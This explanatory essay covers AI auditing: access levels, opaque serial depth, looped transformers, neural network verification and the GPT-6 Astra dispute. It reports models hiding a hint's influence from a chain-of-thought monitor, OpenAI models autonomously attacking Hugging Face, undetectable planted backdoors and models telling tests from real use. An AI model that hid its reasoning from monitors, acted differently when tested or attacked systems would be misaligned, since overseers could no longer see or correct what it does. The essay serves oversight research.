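# What auditors can learn about neural network behaviour from code, architecture and documentation

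## What an auditor can be given, and why code does not state behaviour

In an AI audit, someone other than the builders systematically checks whether claims about an AI system are true or whether it meets given standards. The claims may concern safety, fairness, security or accuracy. According to Diakopoulos (2026) in *Auditing AI Behavior*, audits produce information that other people have to understand and act on.

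Many of the systems now being audited are neural networks, the best known of which are large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. Anyone with an account can test such a model from the outside. A developer may also give an auditor access to things users never see: the source code (the programs people wrote to train the network, run it and connect it to users), the architecture (the fixed plan of its computation), records of how it was built, and details of its deployment. A program's source code describes exactly what the computer will do, but for a neural network it describes a procedure for finding the behaviour and does not contain the behaviour itself.

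### How a neural network is made and run

A neural network is a large calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. The architecture sets the number and width of the layers and how information flows between them. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" step lets the calculation draw on the most relevant parts of the input. Architecture alone does not produce useful behaviour. Training usually starts from random weights, and a language model with random weights produces gibberish.

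Nobody writes the final weights by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment from over 100 independent experts, describes the usual procedure, in which the training program feeds examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce them. The network comes to rely on patterns that this process found in the data. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and a mistake is a poor guess at the next piece.

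The code for all this can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the whole algorithm into 200 lines of Python: a dataset of documents, a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, the routines that work out how to change each weight, a small network similar to GPT-2, a training loop, and an inference loop that generates new text. Everything else, in Karpathy's words, is "just efficiency". An auditor could read all 200 lines without learning what the resulting model writes about, because that depends on the documents. In *training nanogpt on my blog*, Simon Willison describes running Karpathy's earlier nanoGPT script on the text of a personal blog. One command-line option named the dataset, and others set the architecture, including four layers and four attention heads. Changing the dataset option produces a different model from the same script.

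Developers then train leading models further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This score, called the reward signal, may be computed by a few lines of code or by another neural network that imitates human ratings.

Small choices in a training target can have large effects. Cen and Alur (2024) recount in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed ranking system gave an emoji "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower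 in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed Facebook to justify the weighting or drop it. But an auditor could not have seen the link to misinformation from the weighting alone, because finding it took data on actual posts.

Training produces a file of weights. Together with the architecture, the weights determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and the training code is no longer used. Serving software then runs the model for users. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages), filters on inputs and outputs, and often a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. These additions also change behaviour. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026)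 point out that the software around an agent can significantly affect its performance even when the underlying model stays the same. They also note that when a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the cause may be a lack of ability or a line in the system prompt.

### Where the rule sits in ordinary software

A bank's old-fashioned loan program, by comparison, contains a line like "if income is below 20,000, refuse". A reader can find that line, object to it, and know what it does to every applicant.

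An auditor who can find the rule can also learn far more from testing. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes static analysis, reading a program without running it, from dynamic testing, running it and looking at the results. Testing alone covers only the inputs that someone tries. But if the auditor can establish from the code that the program treats a class of inputs identically, one test from that class covers the others. If the loan program uses only income, a few tests with incomes around 20,000 are enough.

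Kroll and colleagues see limits to reading code even here. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that endangered most internet users, passed an open-source review and went unnoticed in public code for two years. Commercial tools designed to catch that class of error also missed it. A program may behave differently depending on the time of day, or on the version of another program it relies on. Rice's theorem also shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given nontrivial property. Particular programs can still be proved correct, especially when their programmers wrote them with proof in mind.

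Neural networks pose a different difficulty because their code has no line like the one about income. Rice's theorem is not really the obstacle, since one pass through a network of fixed size always finishes. The same multiplications and additions run for a harmless request and a dangerous one, so a tester cannot use the code to sort inputs into classes and sample each class. The network distinguishes the two requests through the values of its weights, of which there may be billions, and the source code does not contain those values. Kroll and colleagues made the same point about machine learning in general, writing that the code "only exposes the machine learning method used", while the decision rule comes from the data.

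Some writers disagree, including Kroll, a co-author of the 2017 article. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, against the complaint that black-box software makes the logic of important decisions inscrutable. The 2017 article already makes a similar point when it remarks that choosing to field a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision. This seems right as a point about responsibility, but it gives an auditor with the training code no way to determine what the network does.

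### One script, two opposite classifiers

The smallest possible case makes the point exactly. Take a network with one input x, one weight w and one further adjustable number b. It outputs a probability

p = σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. We interpret p as the probability that an item deserves approval. The training script starts with w = 0 and b = 0, so p is 0.5 for every input. For each example with correct label y (1 for approve, 0 for reject), it computes the error p − y. It then subtracts a positive multiple of the sum of (p − y)x over the examples from w, and a positive multiple of the sum of (p − y) from b. This is the standard training rule for this kind of classifier.

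Dataset A holds two examples: x = 1 with label 1, and x = −1 with label 0. On the first step the sum for w is (0.5 − 1)(1) + (0.5 − 0)(−1) = −1, so w goes up. Dataset B has the same inputs with the labels swapped, so the sum is +1 and w goes down by the same amount. In both cases the two errors cancel in the sum for b, so b stays at 0 throughout. If the script stops after a fixed number of steps, when w has reached 3 on dataset A, then by symmetry w has reached −3 on dataset B.

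The two classifiers have identical code. For x = 1, the one trained on dataset A outputs σ(3), about 0.95, and the one trained on dataset B outputs σ(−3), about 0.05, so one approves the input and the other rejects it.

An auditor can still learn from the code that p must rise steadily with x, fall steadily or stay flat, whatever the data. No version of this classifier can therefore approve middle values of x while rejecting both extremes. With the dataset as well, the auditor can tell which way p will slope before running anything, and here could rerun the script to recover w.

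Neither step carries over easily to a large model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few auditors will rerun the training. The data may also not determine which model results, because the same training data can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, a problem Cen and Alur call "underspecification".

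Adding a second input shows how that happens. Let p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. Each training step then changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. If training stops when the weights add up to 3, a start at (1.5, −1.5) ends at (3, 0), and a start at (−1.5, 1.5) ends at (0, 3). The two classifiers agree whenever x₁ = x₂, as in the training data. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, a combination absent from training, the first outputs 0.95 and the second 0.05. This time the code and the training data are the same, and only the random starting weights differ.

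### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

If the rule is in the weights, what should an auditor ask for? Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the possibilities in a way that later writers on auditing have taken up:

- Black-box access: the auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and analyses the outputs.
- White-box access: the auditor has the full system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing one input) and its gradients (how a result would shift if those numbers changed slightly), and can fine-tune it, that is, train it further.
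- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees information about development and deployment, such as source code, documentation, training settings, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like through the developer's interface but cannot copy the weights.

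Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, not a higher level of it. An auditor who has all the documentation and code but no model cannot run any tests. Authors also define the categories differently. Cen and Alur count source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. Readers of a "white-box" audit therefore need to check what the auditors had access to.

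Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box information helps auditors design and carry out better tests, find clues about possible problems, and trace problems to their sources. For example, developers may have spent weeks or months finding settings for fine-tuning a large model, and an auditor who can reuse them saves that time. An auditor who has seen the developer's test results can test what the developer did not. If an unrepresentative group supplied the training feedback, that suggests which social biases to test for.

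These are arguments, though, and the paper is a survey with no experiment of its own. It cites much more experimental work on white-box access, including work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. For outside-the-box access, the strongest support comes from dataset audits, in which researchers found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training data. These audits show what the data contained, but not how a model behaves after training on it, or whether auditors who have the records find more faults than auditors who do not. Testing whether the records help would require varying auditors' access and counting the faults they find.

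In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a case on performance, because querying the one-input classifier is a better way to find out how well it performs than reading its script. But source code is only one of the things Casper and colleagues ask for, and an auditor may also want to know things that queries can't explain, such as why the labels were the wrong way round.

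Cen and Alur consider training data, training procedure and model "skeleton" (the architecture, and how the parts of a system connect, without the weights). They conclude that each is useful for sanity checks but compatible with models that behave quite differently. Only the trained model avoids this problem, so they hold that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because evidence from queries is certain to come from the system under audit. They grant that auditors cannot learn from queries what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur set a minimum, Casper and colleagues argue that it is too low for rigorous work, and neither would let an auditor rely on documents alone.

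In early 2026, outside auditors still typically had close to the minimum access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with early access to a model often had days instead of weeks to work and only black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning. Their list of what developers could disclose to people who test for dangerous capabilities covers training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety measures, at three levels of detail. It does not include the training code or the network's architecture.

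### Four questions an audit may ask

Diakopoulos observes that the access an auditor needs depends on the scope of the audit and the behaviour being assessed. Much of the dispute over access is easier to follow once it is clear which question the auditor wants to answer. It helps to distinguish four questions, each of which has a different answer for the one-input classifier.

| Question | Answer for the one-input classifier | Evidence that bears on it in a large network |
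|---|---|---|
| What can the system compute? | Only outputs that rise steadily with x, fall steadily or stay flat | Architecture; limits set by the serving software |
| What did its builders train it to do? | Approve x = 1 (dataset A) or approve x = −1 (dataset B) | Training data, reward signal, development records |
| What does it do in tests? | Outputs 0.95 or 0.05 at x = 1 | Queries, inspection of weights and activations, internal test results |
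| What will it do in use? | Depends on the inputs that arrive and on what other software does with p | Deployment details, monitoring, incident reports |

An answer to one of these questions only loosely constrains the answers to the others. Architecture can rule out some behaviours, but it does not determine which of the remaining ones a given model will show. Training records show what the builders rewarded, but as the Facebook case showed, a system can do what its objective rewards and still surprise the people who wrote the objective.

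Tests are direct evidence of behaviour, but they have two weaknesses. First, they cannot cover every input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about 10^47 possible inputs just ten pieces long, and as Kroll and colleagues say of software generally, no amount of testing makes an observer certain about an untried case. Second, conditions in use may differ from those in the test. Even an ordinary classifier may meet inputs that no tester thought of, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. Their claim is even harder to defend for recent language models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, and adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test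 settings from real use.

Systems also change after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or the software around it, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold.

Reading code is useful for finding faults in the software around a model. Suppose an auditor tests the classifier with w = 3 and finds that it gives 0.95 at x = 1. An engineer later rewrites the program that feeds it and mistakenly reverses the sign of every input. Users who send x = 1 now get 0.05. The weights have not changed, the training records are in order, and the earlier test result was accurate. The fault is a stray minus sign in ordinary serving software, and a person reading that code has a fair chance of finding it.

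## What can be proved from a network's architecture

An architecture can rule out some behaviour whatever the training data. The one-input classifier, for example, can never approve middle values while rejecting both extremes. The architectures of large language models mostly limit amounts, such as how much text a model can take in. Of these limits, researchers in 2026 argued most about how much reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down.

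### What the architecture fixes before training

A text-only transformer accepts nothing but sequences of tokens, the pieces of text in its vocabulary. It cannot process a photograph unless its designers add components that turn images into suitable numbers, or the surrounding software supplies a tool that describes images in words. The context length is the maximum number of tokens the model can use at once. If that maximum is 131,072, a longer conversation loses its beginning unless the surrounding software summarises the earlier part.

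The architecture also determines what the model can carry forward from one token to the next. A transformer produces one token each time it runs through its layers (a forward pass), then adds that token to its input and runs again. During a pass, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Serving software stores these intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. But in an ordinary transformer, what a higher layer computes can reach a lower layer only through the token that the pass produces.

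A calculation with more consecutive steps than one pass allows must continue through written tokens. This limit applies only to steps that depend on one another, since a wide network can do billions of multiplications in parallel in one pass. The limit matters for oversight because many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer or action. If long reasoning has to go through that text, developers have some reason to expect signs of it there.

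### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), all at Google DeepMind, made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They used circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, instead of counting layers, because designers do not agree on what a layer is and an attention layer involves more consecutive steps than a simple multiplication. The definition has four steps.

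1. Write the network's computation as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations ("gates") joined by wires. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number.
2. Find the longest route from an input to an output and count the gates along it. That count is the circuit's depth.
3. Many circuits compute the same function, so take the smallest depth among them. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which excludes a giant lookup table holding the answer to every possible input.
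4. Mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to get from earlier readable points to the next one.

For a network that computes the function f, the third step amounts to

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function f is generally intractable. But any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, so in practice researchers write one down and measure the length of its longest path.

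Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which gives a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (depth 1), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two results (depth 2), and applies the ReLU (depth 1), which adds 4 to the depth. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which adds 3, for a total depth of 9.

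The same counting gives a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so depth grows far more slowly than size. The team also published a calculator that needs only the architecture, so an auditor could use it before training starts. It runs in seconds and gives figures about 28% higher than the hand calculations.

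They applied the calculator to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. The result was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They suggest that this design probably lowers depth, but the comparison is weak evidence because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and they ran it on much shorter text.

### Deciding what counts as readable

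The fourth step depends on judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean definition of "interpretable". They suggest testing whether people can use the marked points to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training optimised those points to do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter rule in September 2026. In the November version, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as a readable bottleneck only if it meets these conditions:

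- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output is a token whose meaning comes from that early training, or a marker with a known meaning, such as "end of text".
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data, for instance as an encoding of its activations.

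They add that training must not send gradients back through the tokens, because those gradients would let training reshape the tokens as if they were ordinary internal numbers.

The two groups disagree about a technique in which the model passes forward a weighted blend of several candidate tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend interpretable because it consists of tokens and training has not changed, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's early training did not include such blends. If a model takes 1,000 such steps, its depth is 1,000 times greater under the second view. Anyone who reports a depth therefore has to state which rule they used to calculate it.

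Redwood's rule is also permissive in counting chain-of-thought tokens as readable even if reinforcement learning turns them into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a developer can determine a model's depth from its architecture, training recipe and planned deployment before training it. As a result, a low depth does not guarantee that anyone can understand the text.

The two schemes also use different circuits. A gate in Redwood's scheme can apply any function to two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several in the earlier scheme. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood's upper bound on depth is 1,954 and the earlier scheme's is 4,490, and both are valid. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method to calculate both.

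### The formula, worked for a large model

For a standard transformer, Redwood's depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and S is the sequence length in tokens. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up".

The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, which takes three rounds for eight numbers and about log₂ n rounds for n numbers. Each layer has three sums over the hidden size d and one over the feed-forward section, which the formula assumes is four times as wide. Together these take 4 log₂ d + 2 rounds. Attention adds a sum over the sequence and another over about 128 numbers, the second of which takes 7 rounds. Smaller operations take 8 more, so the constant term is 2 + 7 + 8 = 17. The formula also assumes that every token can attend to all earlier ones, which many current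 models avoid to save computation.

In a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, log₂ 8,192 = 13 and log₂ 131,072 = 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Change to the model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Double the context to 262,144 tokens | 60 × 87 | 5,220 |
| Double the hidden size to 16,384 | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
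| Run the whole stack of layers twice per token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Reason for 1,000 steps in activations instead of text | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Making the model wider or giving it more text hardly changes the depth, while running the layers a second time doubles it. The last row describes designs such as COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta that feeds the network's final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a token.

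Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They estimate that ordinary scaling would double depth every three to four years, so a developer who doubles the number of passes gets several years' growth from one design decision.

Redwood applies the measure to whole systems as well as single models. If agents exchange or save text, the system is no deeper than one forward pass, but if they exchange or store activations, the depth adds up along the chain. An auditor with only the model's architecture could miss this added depth, because the harness may determine what the agents pass to each other.

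### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, a technique called recurrent depth. Raschka, in a September 2026 article on the technique, uses the openly available model Nanbeige4.2-3B as the example. It has 22 transformer blocks, each made up of attention and other operations. Its input goes through all 22 and then through the same 22 again, for 44 block applications. The model stores weights for only 22 blocks but needs about as much computation as a model with 44 different ones.

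Older recurrent neural networks read text one token at a time and pass a hidden state from each token to the next. Nanbeige instead repeats its blocks while processing a single token, and each pass has its own section of the KV cache. The depth per token is therefore limited to about twice that of a 22-block model.

Some looped models let the operator choose the number of loops. Raschka describes a 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 that was trained with randomly varying numbers of loops, so whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64. Its scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and coding benefited from more. The architecture of such a model fixes the depth of one loop, and a deployment setting determines how many times the loop runs. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, raised this possibility in the debate over OpenAI's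 GPT-6 Astra, warning that a developer could increase a loop count that is now set low. An auditor would want to know both the setting in use and the highest setting at which the model still works well.

Looping can also invalidate the per-token bound, depending on how the model uses its cache. Suppose the 60-layer model runs its stack twice per token, and to save memory, the second pass overwrites what the first pass stored. When the model starts its first pass on the next token, its early layers read results from the second pass on the previous token. Information therefore travels from a late stage of computation back to an early one without passing through text. Each token extends the hidden chain by roughly 60 layers, or 5,160 steps, so after 1,000 visible tokens, which might be filler, the chain could be about five million steps long.

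Redwood's September text defined the depth of a looped transformer as the depth of one pass times the number of loops. The November paper adds that if passes share a KV cache across depths, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between passes but released the version with separate caches because it performed better. For an auditor checking a claim about bounded depth, the caching rule is as important as the number of loops, and the rule may appear only in the code that runs the model.

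### How much a depth bound tells an auditor

The number is an upper limit on the consecutive computation a model can do without writing anything out. Auditors cannot tell from it whether a model uses that capacity, or for what. Researchers have trained models to do several reasoning steps in one forward pass instead of writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this training leaves the depth unchanged, although less of the reasoning then appears in the text.

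Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has the more basic objection that a depth limit is informative only if it is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 post, quotes this from Irving's summary of conversations with experts on circuit complexity. Irving considers a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post interprets this as hundreds of layers.

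The theory gives some support to this objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve certain problems, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. For an input of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is 17, and the example model is 5,160 gates deep, about 300 times that. A circuit of this depth could in principle do thousands of dependent steps of arithmetic, though a real transformer probably does far fewer, since most of its gates add up long lists. But neither paper shows that any specific harmful task needs more depth than current models have.

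Researchers have not agreed on a danger level either, and thresholds mean little until people count in the same units. The same post quotes another researcher, Fabien Roger, who set a threshold of 100,000 consecutive operations without readable text and put one pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 400, which would allow 250 loops. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of 8,064 (from 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens), which would allow 12.

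Even with consistent counting, operations that take little compute can dominate the total. Sheffield and colleagues found this in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, so the runs add 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 in total, more than twice the depth of the 60-layer example. The procedure has no learned weights and could not hide any worrying reasoning. Redwood calls the result a flaw in its definition and suggests that developers justify leaving such steps out. That is sensible, but an outsider then has to check the justification as well as the number.

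These weaknesses matter most for small differences. A factor of two may reflect a counting choice, but none of the corrections above would eliminate a factor of 1,000 from reasoning in activations. Looped models with a few passes fall between these cases, and for them an experiment is more useful than another calculation.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family with four loops, the default, and with six and eight. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. A second language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it revealed that the guess had influenced the answer. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the tested model to hide that influence.

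The scoring allows for answers the model would have got right anyway. If the hint raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, at least 30/80, or 37.5%, of the successes with the hint are due to it. A monitor that flags 30% of all successes with the hint therefore scores 30/37.5, or 80%. Scores cannot exceed 100%.

With a prompt to conceal the hint, going from four loops to eight cut the smaller Ouro model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The other five tasks showed no comparable decline. Changes in accuracy and chain-of-thought length did not explain the pattern. In one logic puzzle, an Ouro model treated the user's guess as its target at four loops and as a check at six. At eight loops, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

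This is the most direct evidence so far that extra depth can make a chain of thought less revealing, because the weights stay the same and only the number of loops changes. However, it comes from one small model family, and running a model at twice its default number of loops may change more than its depth. Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same concealment instruction, Nanbeige's average score of 78.75% was the second highest of the seven. The models differ in training as well as architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of looping. It does show that auditors should not assume a model's reasoning is harder to monitor just because the model is looped.

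### Proving a property of a trained network

Depth bounds can be proved without the weights, but proving a claim about a network's actual outputs requires them. The two classifiers with identical code illustrate this. Suppose the claim is that every input x between 0.5 and 1.5 gets an approval probability p above 0.8. With w = 3, p rises with x, so it is enough to check the lowest input, x = 0.5. There p is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, so the claim holds for the whole range. With w = −3, the same input gives about 0.18, so the claim is false.

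Formal verification extends this kind of proof to larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task as showing that

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

where f is the trained network, X is a set of permitted inputs and ψ is the required property of the output. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X that violates ψ. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the set, including those nobody tested. The usual property is local robustness: small changes to a particular image must not change the label the network gives it.

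ReLU units make it hard to prove how a network behaves. Each unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. Once the pattern of active units is fixed, the network is a simple linear formula, but 30 units allow more than a billion patterns. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that no known method is fast in every case, though particular networks may still be easy to check.

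Practical verifiers avoid listing the patterns by calculating ranges. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a method that tracks each range separately gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. The sum is actually 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier using this method would therefore return "unknown" when checking whether the sum stays below 3, although it does. Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other, and complete methods split the problem into cases until they reach a definite answer or run out of time.

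Memory is another constraint, because standard tools have to fit the network's weights and the verifier's intermediate calculations on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the work between two processors. One halved peak memory but loosened the calculated limits by as much as 792 on a network with six layers of 256 units, which left the limits too loose to be useful in practice. The other cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the limits.

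### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks and rules used in an annual competition. The selection below shows the range of what researchers attempt.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
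| ACAS Xu | Helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generates and evaluates road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest network that entrants could try to verify in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters. Their tools had six hours in total to answer 18 questions about it. A tool may time out or answer "unknown", so the network's inclusion does not mean that anyone proved anything about it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did complete a proof for a smaller network, one of the CIFAR-100 networks.

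Parameter counts can also mislead. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters, but only five numbers in its input can vary, so there is much less to check. The image transformers are closer in design to language models, but Gemma 3 1B has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the largest image transformer.

Even a successful proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network rounds at every step. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the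 boundary may still change with the details of execution. An auditor who relies on a proof should therefore ask whether it covers the arithmetic of the deployed system.

For text, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every possible input, which is infeasible even for inputs of ten tokens. Proof becomes feasible only for a set of inputs that a compact rule can describe, such as every prompt that fits a given template, and the result covers only that set. Another approach is to build networks whose output can change only slightly when the input changes slightly. This prevents the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to follow exact procedures, so the guarantee would make the model less capable.

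The hardest part of verifying a language model may be writing down ψ. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that a full mathematical definition of correct behaviour would probably make the neural network unnecessary. Partial definitions are possible for some requirements, such as a bank's rule that changing an applicant's sex, with all else equal, never changes a loan decision, but there is no such formula for "Never help anyone build a weapon". A verifier could use a second neural network as the judge, much as the cGAN benchmark joins an image generator to a network that evaluates its images, but the proof would then cover only the judge's output, and the judge may be wrong.

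Deliberate concealment also limits what auditors can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if certain cryptographic problems are hard enough, a developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient test will detect.

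## GPT-6 Astra's disclosed architecture and its measured behaviour

The argument over hidden computation extended to a commercial product in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published one number about the model's design and many test results, so outsiders could compare the number's implications with the model's measured behaviour. Much of the dispute remains open because they could not see the design itself.

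### What OpenAI confirmed

The dispute began on 1 September, two days before the release. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a new technique had improved Astra's performance but meant that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their "thinking". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source identified the technique as recurrent depth, the looping of layers.

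Safety researchers objected at once. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought OpenAI might be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

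A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on social media that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture changes.

Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of looped transformers to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the recurrence, but Pachocki's post does not mention loops. Raschka (2026) still wrote of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, six days after the release.

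| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It uses recurrent depth | Anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the technique to keep reasoning legible | Press reports, including Kahn's account of researchers' remarks |
| It runs three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |

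### What the factor of two leaves open

If the figure is right, Astra cannot reason for hundreds or thousands of steps in its activations before writing anything, so it must still write out long chains of dependent steps.

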